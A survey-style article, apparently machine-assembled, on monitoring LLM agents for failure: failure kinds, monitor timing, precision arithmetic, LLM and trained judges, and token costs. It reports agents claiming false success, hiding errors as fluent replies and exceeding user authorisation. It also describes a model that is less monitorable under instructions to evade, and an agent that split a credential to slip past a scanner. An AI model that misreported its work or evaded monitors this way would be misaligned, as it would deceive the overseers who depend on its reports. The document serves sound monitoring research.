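# Monitoring LLM agents for failure: methods, cost and coverage

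## Agent runs, the ways they fail and how monitors are scored

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model works on a task in a loop. The model writes an output, which may contain a call to a tool such as a search function or a booking system. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next output. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or turns. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and operate websites, often without a person reviewing each task. A monitor is any program or model that reads an agent's run and decides whether to raise an alarm. An LLM judge is a monitor that is itself an LLM, prompted or trained to give a verdict.

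### One booking, step by step

One example of an agent's job is the airline service desk in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of agents. The agent has a written policy and thirteen tools. It can reach the database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations only through those tools. A second language model plays the customer.

Suppose the customer asks to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday. The agent looks up the reservation, checks the policy on changes, searches Thursday's flights, quotes the difference in fare, waits for the customer to agree, calls the tool that changes the booking and confirms the new date. Each turn of the loop is a step, made up of the model's output, any tool call in it, and the result. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes a step as $c_t = (a_t, o_t)$, where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_t$ is what comes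 back. For a task $q$, the prefix after $t$ steps is the run so far, $(q, c_1, \ldots, c_t)$. The trajectory is the full record, which is the prefix after the last step. A monitor that works during the run has only the prefix. Telemetry is the broader term for whatever an operator can record from outside the model at each step: text, tool calls, results, errors, timing and sometimes the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

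Even a full trajectory may not show whether the agent completed the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. τ-bench likewise checks the database. An annotator sets the correct end state in advance, and a run passes only if the final database matches it and the agent's replies contain the facts the customer needed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass this test and still break the rules, for instance by changing a booking before the customer has agreed. A live airline has no annotated end state for each new request, so a monitor must usually infer failure from less information.

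### Nine kinds of failure

The failure names below mostly follow *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), with additions from other work. Published taxonomies divide failures into finer categories. The right-hand column shows what would appear on an ordinary server dashboard, which tracks errors, requests and response times.

| Failure | In the booking example | On the dashboard |
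|---|---|---|
| Crash | The harness dies during the flight search | An exception |
| Loop | The agent runs the same Thursday search twenty times | More traffic than usual; every call succeeds |
| Cascade of tool errors | The booking tool rejects a payment ID, and the agent tries one wrong ID after another | A run of error responses |
| Goal drift | The agent starts comparing hotels and never returns to the flight | Ordinary calls |
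| Corrupted tool result | The search returns Wednesday's flights under Thursday's date | A valid response |
| Invented figure | The agent quotes a $40 change fee that appears in no policy or tool result | Nothing |
| Early stop | The agent finds a suitable flight, then ends the conversation without changing the booking | A normal close |
| False success | The agent confirms Thursday; the database still holds Tuesday | A normal close |
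| Action beyond the request | The agent moves the flight and also cancels the return leg | A successful write |

One run can contain several of these failures. A corrupted search result may lead the agent to choose the wrong flight, and the agent may then report a false success when its attempt to book that flight fails.

Server dashboards suit software that reports its own faults. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) contrasts agents with microservices (small networked programs), whose errors usually carry a code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment ID that is missing from the customer's profile. But the tool does not enforce the policy's baggage allowances, which depend on membership tier and cabin, so if the agent charges for the wrong number of bags, the server still logs a successful call. When a tool itself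 fails, the call usually ends in an error, a timeout or malformed data, but *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) concerns failures that return a well-formed wrong answer.

A silent failure is a run that misses its goal without a technical signal such as an exception, error code or latency spike (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*). Sometimes there was a signal, but the agent hid it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies one personal-assistant system, in production since March 2026 with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. In some of its silent failures, the model turned an internal error into fluent, believable content for the user. Data from a single system cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that it can happen despite extensive conventional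 testing.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often failed runs end in false success, where the agent claims to have done something it had not. It covered 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and used text patterns to sort the 1,730 failures by their closing messages. The patterns agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200. False success occurred in 616 of the failures, or 36%. The share was 45% in the airline domain, 47% in retail and only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can check the state of the system independently. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the share was 76%, but that figure covers older models such as GPT-4o and only the failed runs in which the agent had filed an explicit status. False success is common, but its frequency depends so heavily on the setting that no single percentage can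 be applied to a new deployment.

### Before an action, during the run, or afterwards

A blocking monitor must finish its check before the agent can act. In the booking example, it would hold the call that cancels the return leg until the check is done. Only blocking can reliably prevent an irreversible action, but the agent has to wait at every action the monitor checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends blocking checks where starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks where delay matters more than some wasted work. For side effects such as cancellations, it suggests pausing the run for human approval and saving its state so that it can resume later. A monitor can also block the final message, which gives an operator a chance to hold back a false confirmation. An early stop is harder to block because the failure is a call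 the agent never made.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a widely used blocking monitor. In its "auto mode", a model checks riskier tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a set of 10,000 from employees' real work. It let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone past what the user authorised. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and looks for another route. The harness calls in a person only after three refusals in a row, or twenty in total.

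Human approval is the obvious alternative, but it may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, though Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no codebase of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to production.

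An asynchronous monitor reads the run while the agent carries on, so it adds no delay. It can cut off a loop, save the remaining budget or call a person before the agent does more damage, but it cannot undo a booking change that went through while it was still computing. Huang and colleagues give the example of a phone-support run that failed at step 20. Their monitor raised its alarm at step 13, when the agent was repeating repairs without touching the network setting that mattered. Seven steps are enough to intervene, though one illustrative run doesn't show how large the margin usually is. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) frames timing as a choice at each point between alerting now and waiting for more evidence. The right balance depends on the application, since the earliest warning may matter most in a safety-critical system, while avoiding false alarms may matter more at a busy support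 desk.

A monitor that runs after the agent finishes can use the whole trajectory and, if the operator allows it, the final state of the database. It is too late to save any steps, but the task may still be recoverable. For example, staff who learn that a booking never changed can fix it before the customer flies. How often this works depends on how many failed runs had already passed their decisive step, the earliest step at which the failure was settled. Studies define that step in slightly different ways. Naagarajan and Streif define it as the first action after which the correct end state is out of reach. They replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs and could confirm such a step in only 66 (11%). The share was nearly 40% for airline failures and about 2% for retail ones. In most of the other runs, the agent had given up with the goal still reachable, so a late alarm could have rescued the task.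 However, the agent succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, and a better agent may well fail in different proportions.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

Recall is the share of real failures that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags. Both can also apply to single steps or actions, as in the auto mode figures, where a 17% miss rate means 83% recall. Precision answers the question that the person reading the alarms will ask, namely what share of the flagged runs really failed. Unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, it depends directly on how common failure is. If a fraction $p$ of runs fail, and the monitor has recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, then

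$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

If 5% of 1,000 runs fail, a monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 40 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 healthy runs. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are real, a precision of about 30%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 34%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 81%. On a test set where half the runs fail, the original monitor would have a precision of 89%, so precision measured on a balanced benchmark can greatly overstate precision in a deployment where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their own detector to rank runs for review, not to replace the review.

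Low precision also tires reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, cite cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many false, and routinely miss the ones that matter. Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline with approval prompts, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

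A monitor that checks every step can raise a false alarm at any of them, so its false-alarm rate per run is higher than its rate per step. If its errors are independent, a healthy run of $n$ steps draws at least one false alarm with probability $1-(1-f)^n$, where $f$ is the false-alarm rate per step. With $f$ at 1% and 50 steps, the probability is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. Keeping it to 10% would require a per-step rate of about 0.2%. Auto mode's 0.4% rate gives a one-in-three chance of at least one needless block over 100 calls. Real errors tend to cluster, because a healthy run that looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next. The alarms then fall in fewer runs, so the true share of healthy runs with an alarm is likely to be lower than the formula gives.

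Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failed run as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it is a poor guide to how many failures a monitor will catch at a particular threshold. Dubey applied a statistical monitor to 1,882 runs recorded by another project and got an AUROC of 0.745. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch.

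All of these measures average over types of failure. A monitor with 80% recall may catch every loop but no false successes, if loops make up 80% of the failures in the test. Evaluations should also report coverage separately, meaning the set of failure types that a monitor has been shown to detect.

Two common claims about monitors need testing. The first is that an LLM judge can read anything in a run but is slow and costly. According to Dubey, judging every step costs more than the agent itself. The second is that cheaper monitors can score a step in under a millisecond but each detect fewer kinds of failure. The first claim also rests on an assumption that needs testing, that a judge able to read everything will notice what went wrong.

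## How a language model judges another agent's run, and where it errs

An LLM judge is given a prompt containing the record of a run and a question about it. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, for example, the prompt consists of the task instruction, the trajectory and a few guidelines, such as to look for errors and inconsistencies. The judge writes an analysis and ends with a verdict of true or false. The accuracy of the verdict depends a good deal on how much of the run the judge sees and what it has to check.

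### What the judge sees

A long run may not fit into a prompt, so designers often shorten it. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges of web-browsing agents received the goal, the web address and action at each step, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and up to 12,000 characters of a text version of the final page. They got no screenshots and no text from earlier pages. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a desktop computer, instead sends the whole run in one request. A request with hundreds of screenshots can reach 500 megabytes, and the method worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

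A judge can seem to detect faults it cannot see. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a refund desk where a scripted agent correctly follows a six-step procedure, then inserted a single fault into copies of the correct runs. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, and the customer would still get the same reply. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the fault-free originals equally often, so it was not detecting the faults.

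When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Part of the gain came from the instruction. When the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their originals, compared with 100 points when it was told to check each step. The test was easy because every correct run followed the same script, so a deviation stood out more than it would among a real agent's varied runs. Even so, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters failed it by flagging all 100 clean runs.

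### From a verdict to a score

The simplest verdict is a yes or no for the whole run. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* instead identifies, for every step, the subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress towards it. This shows an operator where a run stalled, but it also gives the judge many more chances to be wrong.

To rank runs for review, an operator needs a number. Advani had each judge return two fields, whether the agent completed the task and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and turned them into a suspicion score:

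$$s = \begin{cases} 1-c & \text{if the judge answers "completed"} \\ c & \text{if the judge answers "not completed".} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the airline agent confirms Thursday's flight without changing the booking. If the judge outputs "completed" with confidence 0.9, the run's score is 0.1. If it outputs "not completed" with confidence 0.7, the score is 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the judge's verdicts. A threshold of 0.3 also flags runs that the judge marked "completed" with confidence below 0.7.

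Lowering the threshold helps only if the judge's stated confidence is informative. At Mohammadi's refund desk, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points for the judge that checked every step and 25 points for the one that saw only the reply. Both judges used the same model, so an operator can't assume that a model that is well calibrated in one setup will be well calibrated in another.

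An operator with access to the judge's token probabilities can use those instead. They ask the judge whether a step contains a critical error, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". The operator can also ask several times and count the votes, but Mohammadi found no measurable gain from a majority of three over a single answer.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

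Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A judge that can read this reasoning may find evidence that isn't in the actions, such as a remark that the agent is guessing a payment ID. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from such reasoning. The reasoning must contain the relevant information in a form the monitor can understand, but it doesn't have to include every thought. If an agent multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

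An agent's reasoning can also mislead a judge. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes long chains of thought, had the highest share of false successes among its failures, at 79%. In those runs it tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. A judge that reads this reasoning has another argument for accepting the false claim.

The newest models may also give judges less evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

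The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it does not show how often Astra would leave an ordinary mistake out of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is some evidence that Astra behaves better, but it is weaker because Astra is also harder to monitor.

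Monitorability is hard to measure. In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers sample a model 30 times with an intervention meant to induce a behaviour and 30 times without it, then check whether a monitor can spot the behaviour. In small samples, the behaviour may appear more often with the intervention purely by chance, and the monitor is then marked down for missing an effect that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues traced an apparent drop in monitorability during one training run to this problem. They published a correction in April 2026, five months before the Astra results, so the same error is unlikely to explain those results.

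### Judging a run before it ends

A judge of a finished run can compare the agent's last message with everything before it, but a judge that works alongside the agent sees only the steps so far. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, call judging a run in progress "online auditing". After every step, the judge either lets the run continue or raises an alarm, which stops the run. The alarm names the step that went wrong and, where several agents work together, the agent responsible.

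The judge should raise its alarm at the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues define this as the earliest step $k$ at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one could have led to success. Read literally, this definition often picks too early a step, because changing step 2 might also have saved a run that went wrong at step 6. Their labelling procedure therefore also requires the step to contain a substantive error that caused the failure. If the airline agent misreads the search results and books a Wednesday flight three steps later, the decisive step is the misreading. Naagarajan and Streif's definition would not count the misreading, because the agent could still have booked the right flight at that point.

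To train a judge for this task, Zhang and colleagues needed failed runs with a known decisive step and healthy runs without hidden errors. They built AFTraj-2K, a collection of 2,272 runs in which small teams of agents worked on maths problems, programming exercises and research questions. A successful run counted as healthy only if its answer matched the reference, no tool call failed, and a GPT-5.4 judge found every turn consistent with its subgoal. This left 1,158 healthy runs.

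More than half of the 1,114 failed runs began as healthy ones. The researchers replaced one of the agent's turns with a faulty one, such as a slip in a calculation or a misread test result. In one programming run, a tool reports that all tests passed, but the rewritten turn claims that the code has an off-by-one error. For research tasks, they could re-run the agents from the altered step, so that the later steps showed how the agents actually responded to the error. They discarded any run that still reached the right answer.

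The remaining failures occurred naturally, so the researchers had to find the decisive step. Five calls to GPT-5.4, each given the correct answer, proposed up to three candidates apiece. Three more calls checked whether each candidate existed, contained a substantive error, caused the failure and had no earlier cause. A candidate passed only if at least two of these three calls confirmed that it met all four criteria. The labels are therefore also LLM verdicts, although the models that produced them were given the correct answer and the whole run.

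**The two training stages.** Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first stage used 1,902 pairs of prefixes. One prefix in each pair stops just before the decisive step, where the right verdict is "continue". The other includes that step, so the right verdict is an alarm. The two differ by a single turn, which prevents the model from relying on the topic or the rough length of the run. For a prefix $x$, a right verdict $v^*$ and a wrong verdict $v$, training minimises the average of

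$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v^*\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^*\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the model makes the right verdict more likely, relative to the wrong one, than the original model did.

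The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model gave eight answers to each prefix, and training favoured the answers that earned more reward than the others in the group. A correct "continue" earned 1. An alarm on a healthy prefix, or a "continue" on a failed one, earned −1. A correct alarm earned a weighted sum of two scores, one for naming the right agent and one for the step:

$$r_{\text{step}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{k}-k^*)^2}{2\sigma_{\text{step}}^2}\right).$$

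Here $\hat{k}$ is the step the judge selected, $k^*$ is the decisive step, and $\sigma_{\text{step}}$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the distance between them grows. A close answer still gets some reward, so the model can improve before it locates any step exactly.

The trained judge AgentForesight-7B and its competitors judged every prefix of 332 test runs, 169 of them healthy and 163 failed.

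| Judge | Exact-F1 | Average distance from the decisive step | False-alarm rate per healthy run | Failed runs with the exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 66.44 | 0.59 | 2.37% | 59.51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.56 | 1.77 | 43.20% | 53.99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.65 | 1.94 | 59.76% | 47.24% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.74 | 2.19 | 67.86% | 38.04% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.43 | 2.67 | 85.80% | 38.04% |
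| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 25.53 | 2.85 | 68.64% | 33.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 21.05 | 2.75 | 46.15% | 36.20% |

Exact-F1 is the harmonic mean of the last column and precision, which is the share of alarms that identified the right step. Zhang and colleagues define precision over failed runs only. Under that definition, Exact-F1 can't be lower than the value in the last column, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is. The published values fit if alarms on healthy runs also count against precision.

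The headline gap of 20 points mainly reflects training that reduced false alarms. AgentForesight-7B located the exact step in 97 failed runs, only modestly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 88. On healthy runs, AgentForesight-7B raised 4 false alarms and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised 73. False alarms matter because the model judges each run repeatedly. If errors were independent, an error rate of only 5% per prefix would produce DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false-alarm rate over 11 or 12 steps.

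AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm somewhere in 125 of the 163 failed runs, a recall of 77%. If 5% of an operator's runs fail, its precision would be about 63%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would be at most 11% even with perfect recall. The 63% is uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be 6%, which would lower the precision to about 40%.

The advantage also depends on the kind of failure. AgentForesight-7B led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 27 points of Exact-F1 on maths and 30 on programming, where most or all of the faults were injected. On research tasks, where most failures were natural, it led by only 7 points (48.70 against 41.77). It may have learned to recognise how the researchers wrote faults, although errors in maths and code may also be easier to locate. The first training stage alone raised Exact-F1 from 21 to 36, the second alone raised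 it to 50, and the two together raised it to 66.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the judge on Who&When, an outside collection of failed runs. It identified the exact step that went wrong in 57.69% of cases, against 38.10% for GPT-4.1. The two percentages can't be shares of the same set of runs. They fit 15 of 26 and 16 of 42, for example, so each judge's score probably covers only the runs on which it raised an alarm. If so, the comparison ignores the failures each judge missed. Who&When contains no healthy runs, so the low false-alarm rate remains untested outside AFTraj-2K.

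### A second trained judge

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on far more data, using only artificial faults. They took successful runs from an existing collection covering 13 tasks, altered one step in each, and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the altered step had happened. Some alterations caused the task to fail through flawed reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others added a pointless loop or detour to a run that still succeeded. In the rest, the agent carried on after the task had become impossible or was already complete. Pairing each altered run with its original gave 63,484 runs. Human reviewers checked 500 of these and agreed with the labelled step in 94.5% of them.

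This method is cheap, and the position of every fault is known. But a model invented what happened after each fault, including the results of later tool calls, so these runs may differ from what an agent would encounter in practice.

Liu and colleagues used the data to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on normal and faulty runs, rose from 70.4% to 81.8%. Its success rate at locating the fault rose from 5.5% to 53.8%. To succeed, the model had to name the exact step and produce text that roughly matched the faulty content. The researchers required the text because models could score about 71.5% on position alone without identifying the fault, which suggests that the inserted faults were in rather predictable places.

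Some of the gain from training carried over to unfamiliar tasks. A judge trained without the tasks set in simulated physical environments scored 83.1% macro-F1 on them, against 83.8% for a judge trained on them. It located faults less well, at 38.3% against 52.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models of any size cannot locate errors, but the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters. Their results show that training a small judge helps, but provide little evidence about today's large models.

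### Why judges accept false success

Advani's false-success study is the most direct test of whether a judge notices that an agent's closing claim is untrue. It used τ²-bench runs and 1,879 runs from AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. The judges' τ²-bench sample had 295 runs, split roughly equally among false successes, genuine successes and honest failures, in which the agent says it could not finish. Five models judged this sample under five prompts. Three of them also judged it with the benchmark's task specification, which includes the list of actions the agent should have taken. The table gives the AUROC for separating false from genuine successes.

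| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Whole run and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Agent's text removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Whole run, to be read turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
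| Whole run and the task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No setting has an AUROC above 0.65, and many are close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With about 100 runs in each group, these scores have a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences between prompts could be chance. The last row is the most surprising because the best score was only 0.632, even though the judge had the list of expected actions and could compare it with the actions in the transcript.

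Advani attributes the judges' failures to the agents' confident closing language. A message such as "your refund has been processed" appears in both false and genuine successes, but judges treat it as evidence of success. Three of the judges gave runs with such messages suspicion scores that were on average 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those for runs whose closing message admitted failure. Some gap is reasonable because an admission is real evidence of failure, but a similar gap remained when Advani left out the honest failures with explicit admissions.

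Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite honest closing messages to claim success, leaving the rest of each run unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. The wording clearly affects verdicts, but it is unlikely to explain all of the judges' errors, because they still did poorly when they never saw the closing message. They also seem to have trouble checking tool calls against the request.

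Results from Mohammadi's refund desk suggest a similar weakness. The judge caught every skipped check and wrong refund, but only 9 of 50 promises that the agent had invented in its reply. Those promises came from four invented sentences, and the judge flagged one of them every time and the other three almost never. It checked the agent's steps carefully but did not reliably check the final message against them.

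The AppWorld part of Advani's study is weaker evidence than it seems from the numbers. The judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. GPT-4o achieved the best AUROC, 0.537, when told that read-only calls cannot change anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 with the calls alone and 0.274 when also given the task and that hint. Advani attributes this to the judges treating long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completed work.

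But every AppWorld run in this test had failed, so the right answer was always "not completed". The AUROC measures whether judges found the false successes more suspicious than the honest failures. A judge that gave the right answer every time with the same confidence would still score 0.5. The low scores do show a bias towards runs with certain patterns of calls, but they don't measure how well the judges tell failure from success.

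### A text classifier on the same runs

Advani also trained small classifiers to detect false success. They count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to rarer ones, and pass the results to a model such as logistic regression or a set of decision trees. On τ²-bench, the decision-tree version had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The decision-tree version took about 1 millisecond per run, compared with about 4 seconds for a call to a judge.

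The comparison may be flawed because the text patterns behind Advani's labels look for phrases such as "has been processed" in closing messages, and the classifier reads those same messages. Every false success contains such a phrase and a genuine success need not, so the classifier could partly be relearning the search rule. Advani ran two checks on τ²-bench. Removing the 30 most important features lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939, and a classifier that never saw the closing message still reached 0.924. The 0.940 and 0.939 come from a random split of the runs, where the same task can appear in both training and test data, and the 0.924 appears to as well. A classifier could then do well by learning which tasks agents tend to get wrong, so the 0.83 on new tasks is a safer estimate.

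On AppWorld, the classifier reached 0.95 using only the names of the calls. The labels there came from a status field in which the agent declared success or failure, so they did not depend on the search rule. However, the classifier was separating false successes from honest failures, which an operator could do by reading the status field. The result shows that false successes have a recognisable pattern of calls, with a lot of reading and little writing. Because both groups were failed runs, it does not show that the classifier could tell failed runs from successful ones.

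In Advani's comparison, a reviewer who can read only the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs would see 72% of the false successes if the classifier picked the runs, and only 13% if the best judge did. However, the two figures come from different mixtures of runs. The reported recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes.

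The classifier still does better when each monitor is compared with random flagging. Half of the runs it flagged were false successes, about seven times their share of the test set. Of the runs the judge flagged, 58% were false successes, only slightly above the 45% that random flagging would give. The classifier also had the higher AUROC, 0.83 against 0.64, a measure that does not depend on the share of false successes in the test set. The two monitors caught partly different runs, and a weighted average of their scores raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855.

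The classifier's main limit is that it needs labelled runs from the setting where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC was at best about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the logistic regression version back to 0.83. The judges needed no labelled examples. The judges tested were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might narrow the gap.

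### Judges from 2026

The best evidence on newer judges comes from *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), which covers long tasks on desktop computers. The researchers asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. The median recording has 121 steps. Swapping the recordings within a pair matches each instruction with a competent run that does the wrong thing. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. Success can be hard for people to judge too. The researchers excluded 327 of the 850 recordings paired with their own instructions because they could not resolve reviewers' concerns.

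They then divided the tests into an easier and a harder set by how often three other models had judged each one correctly. Some judges received the whole run in one prompt. Others worked as agents, using tools to open the screenshots they selected. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on valid runs and accuracy on mismatched runs, so guessing scores 50%. An unreadable verdict counts as an error.

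| Judge | Recall, harder set | False-alarm rate, harder set | Balanced accuracy, harder set | Balanced accuracy, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 90.0% | 28.2% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5, one prompt | 80.7% | 43.6% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | 89.7% | 34.4% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 75.4% | 23.3% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 65.4% | 24.7% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
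| Qwen 3.6 27B, one prompt | 61.5% | 6.2% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

On the easier set, several judges exceed 90%, far above any result in Advani's study. On the harder set, GPT-5.5 with tools catches nine in ten mismatches but also rejects more than a quarter of valid runs. If 5% of runs failed, its precision would be about 14%. Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, would reach about 34% when given the whole run at once, but would miss nearly four in ten failures. An operator who chose by balanced accuracy alone would pick GPT-5.5 and get many more false alarms than with Qwen. These rates come from runs selected for difficulty, so precision should be higher on ordinary work.

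Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7. Looking up evidence seems to help a judge only if it is good at deciding what to look for.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of failure. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, where GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus were among the judges, the conventional language models detected looping well, with an F1 score of 84% to 90%, because a loop is visible in the list of actions. For unwanted side effects, their F1 was only 27% to 34%. However, the test contained just 19 runs with side effects, and the judges saw page text only from the last page, so they may not have seen some of the evidence. Judges with the full record also miss side effects. In *AgentHorizon*, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a 195-step run in which the user had published changelog text that was not requested in the instruction.

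None of these results shows how 2026 judges handle false success. The *AgentHorizon* recordings show people at work, so they contain no closing message from an agent that might mislead a judge. GPT-5.5's gain from tools suggests that tools might also help judges catch false success. A judge for the airline desk could look up the reservation in the database to check whether the agent had changed it.

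## What an LLM judge costs in tokens, money and delay

Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. They charge for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and charge a higher rate for output tokens, which the model generates. A judge's input is far longer than its output, so its cost depends mainly on how much of the run each prompt includes and how often the judge is called.

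### Counting the tokens

Suppose a run has $n$ steps and each step adds $c$ tokens to the record. A judge that reads the finished run once takes in $cn$ tokens. A judge that rereads the whole prefix after every step takes in $c$ tokens after step 1, $2c$ after step 2, and so on, which adds up to

$$c(1+2+\cdots+n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A judge that rereads the whole transcript after every step processes 1.275 million tokens over a run of 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, compared with 50,000 if it reads the transcript once at the end. Doubling the run to 100 steps doubles the tokens for a single reading but roughly quadruples them for rereading.

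An operator can limit this growth by showing the judge only the last $k$ steps. The total is then about $kcn$, or slightly less because the first few prompts are shorter. With $k=5$, the example needs 240,000 tokens. But a judge that sees only five steps will miss a failure spread over more than five. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that split a login credential into two disguised fragments to get past a scanner, then reassembled them later. Each step of such a failure can look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops.

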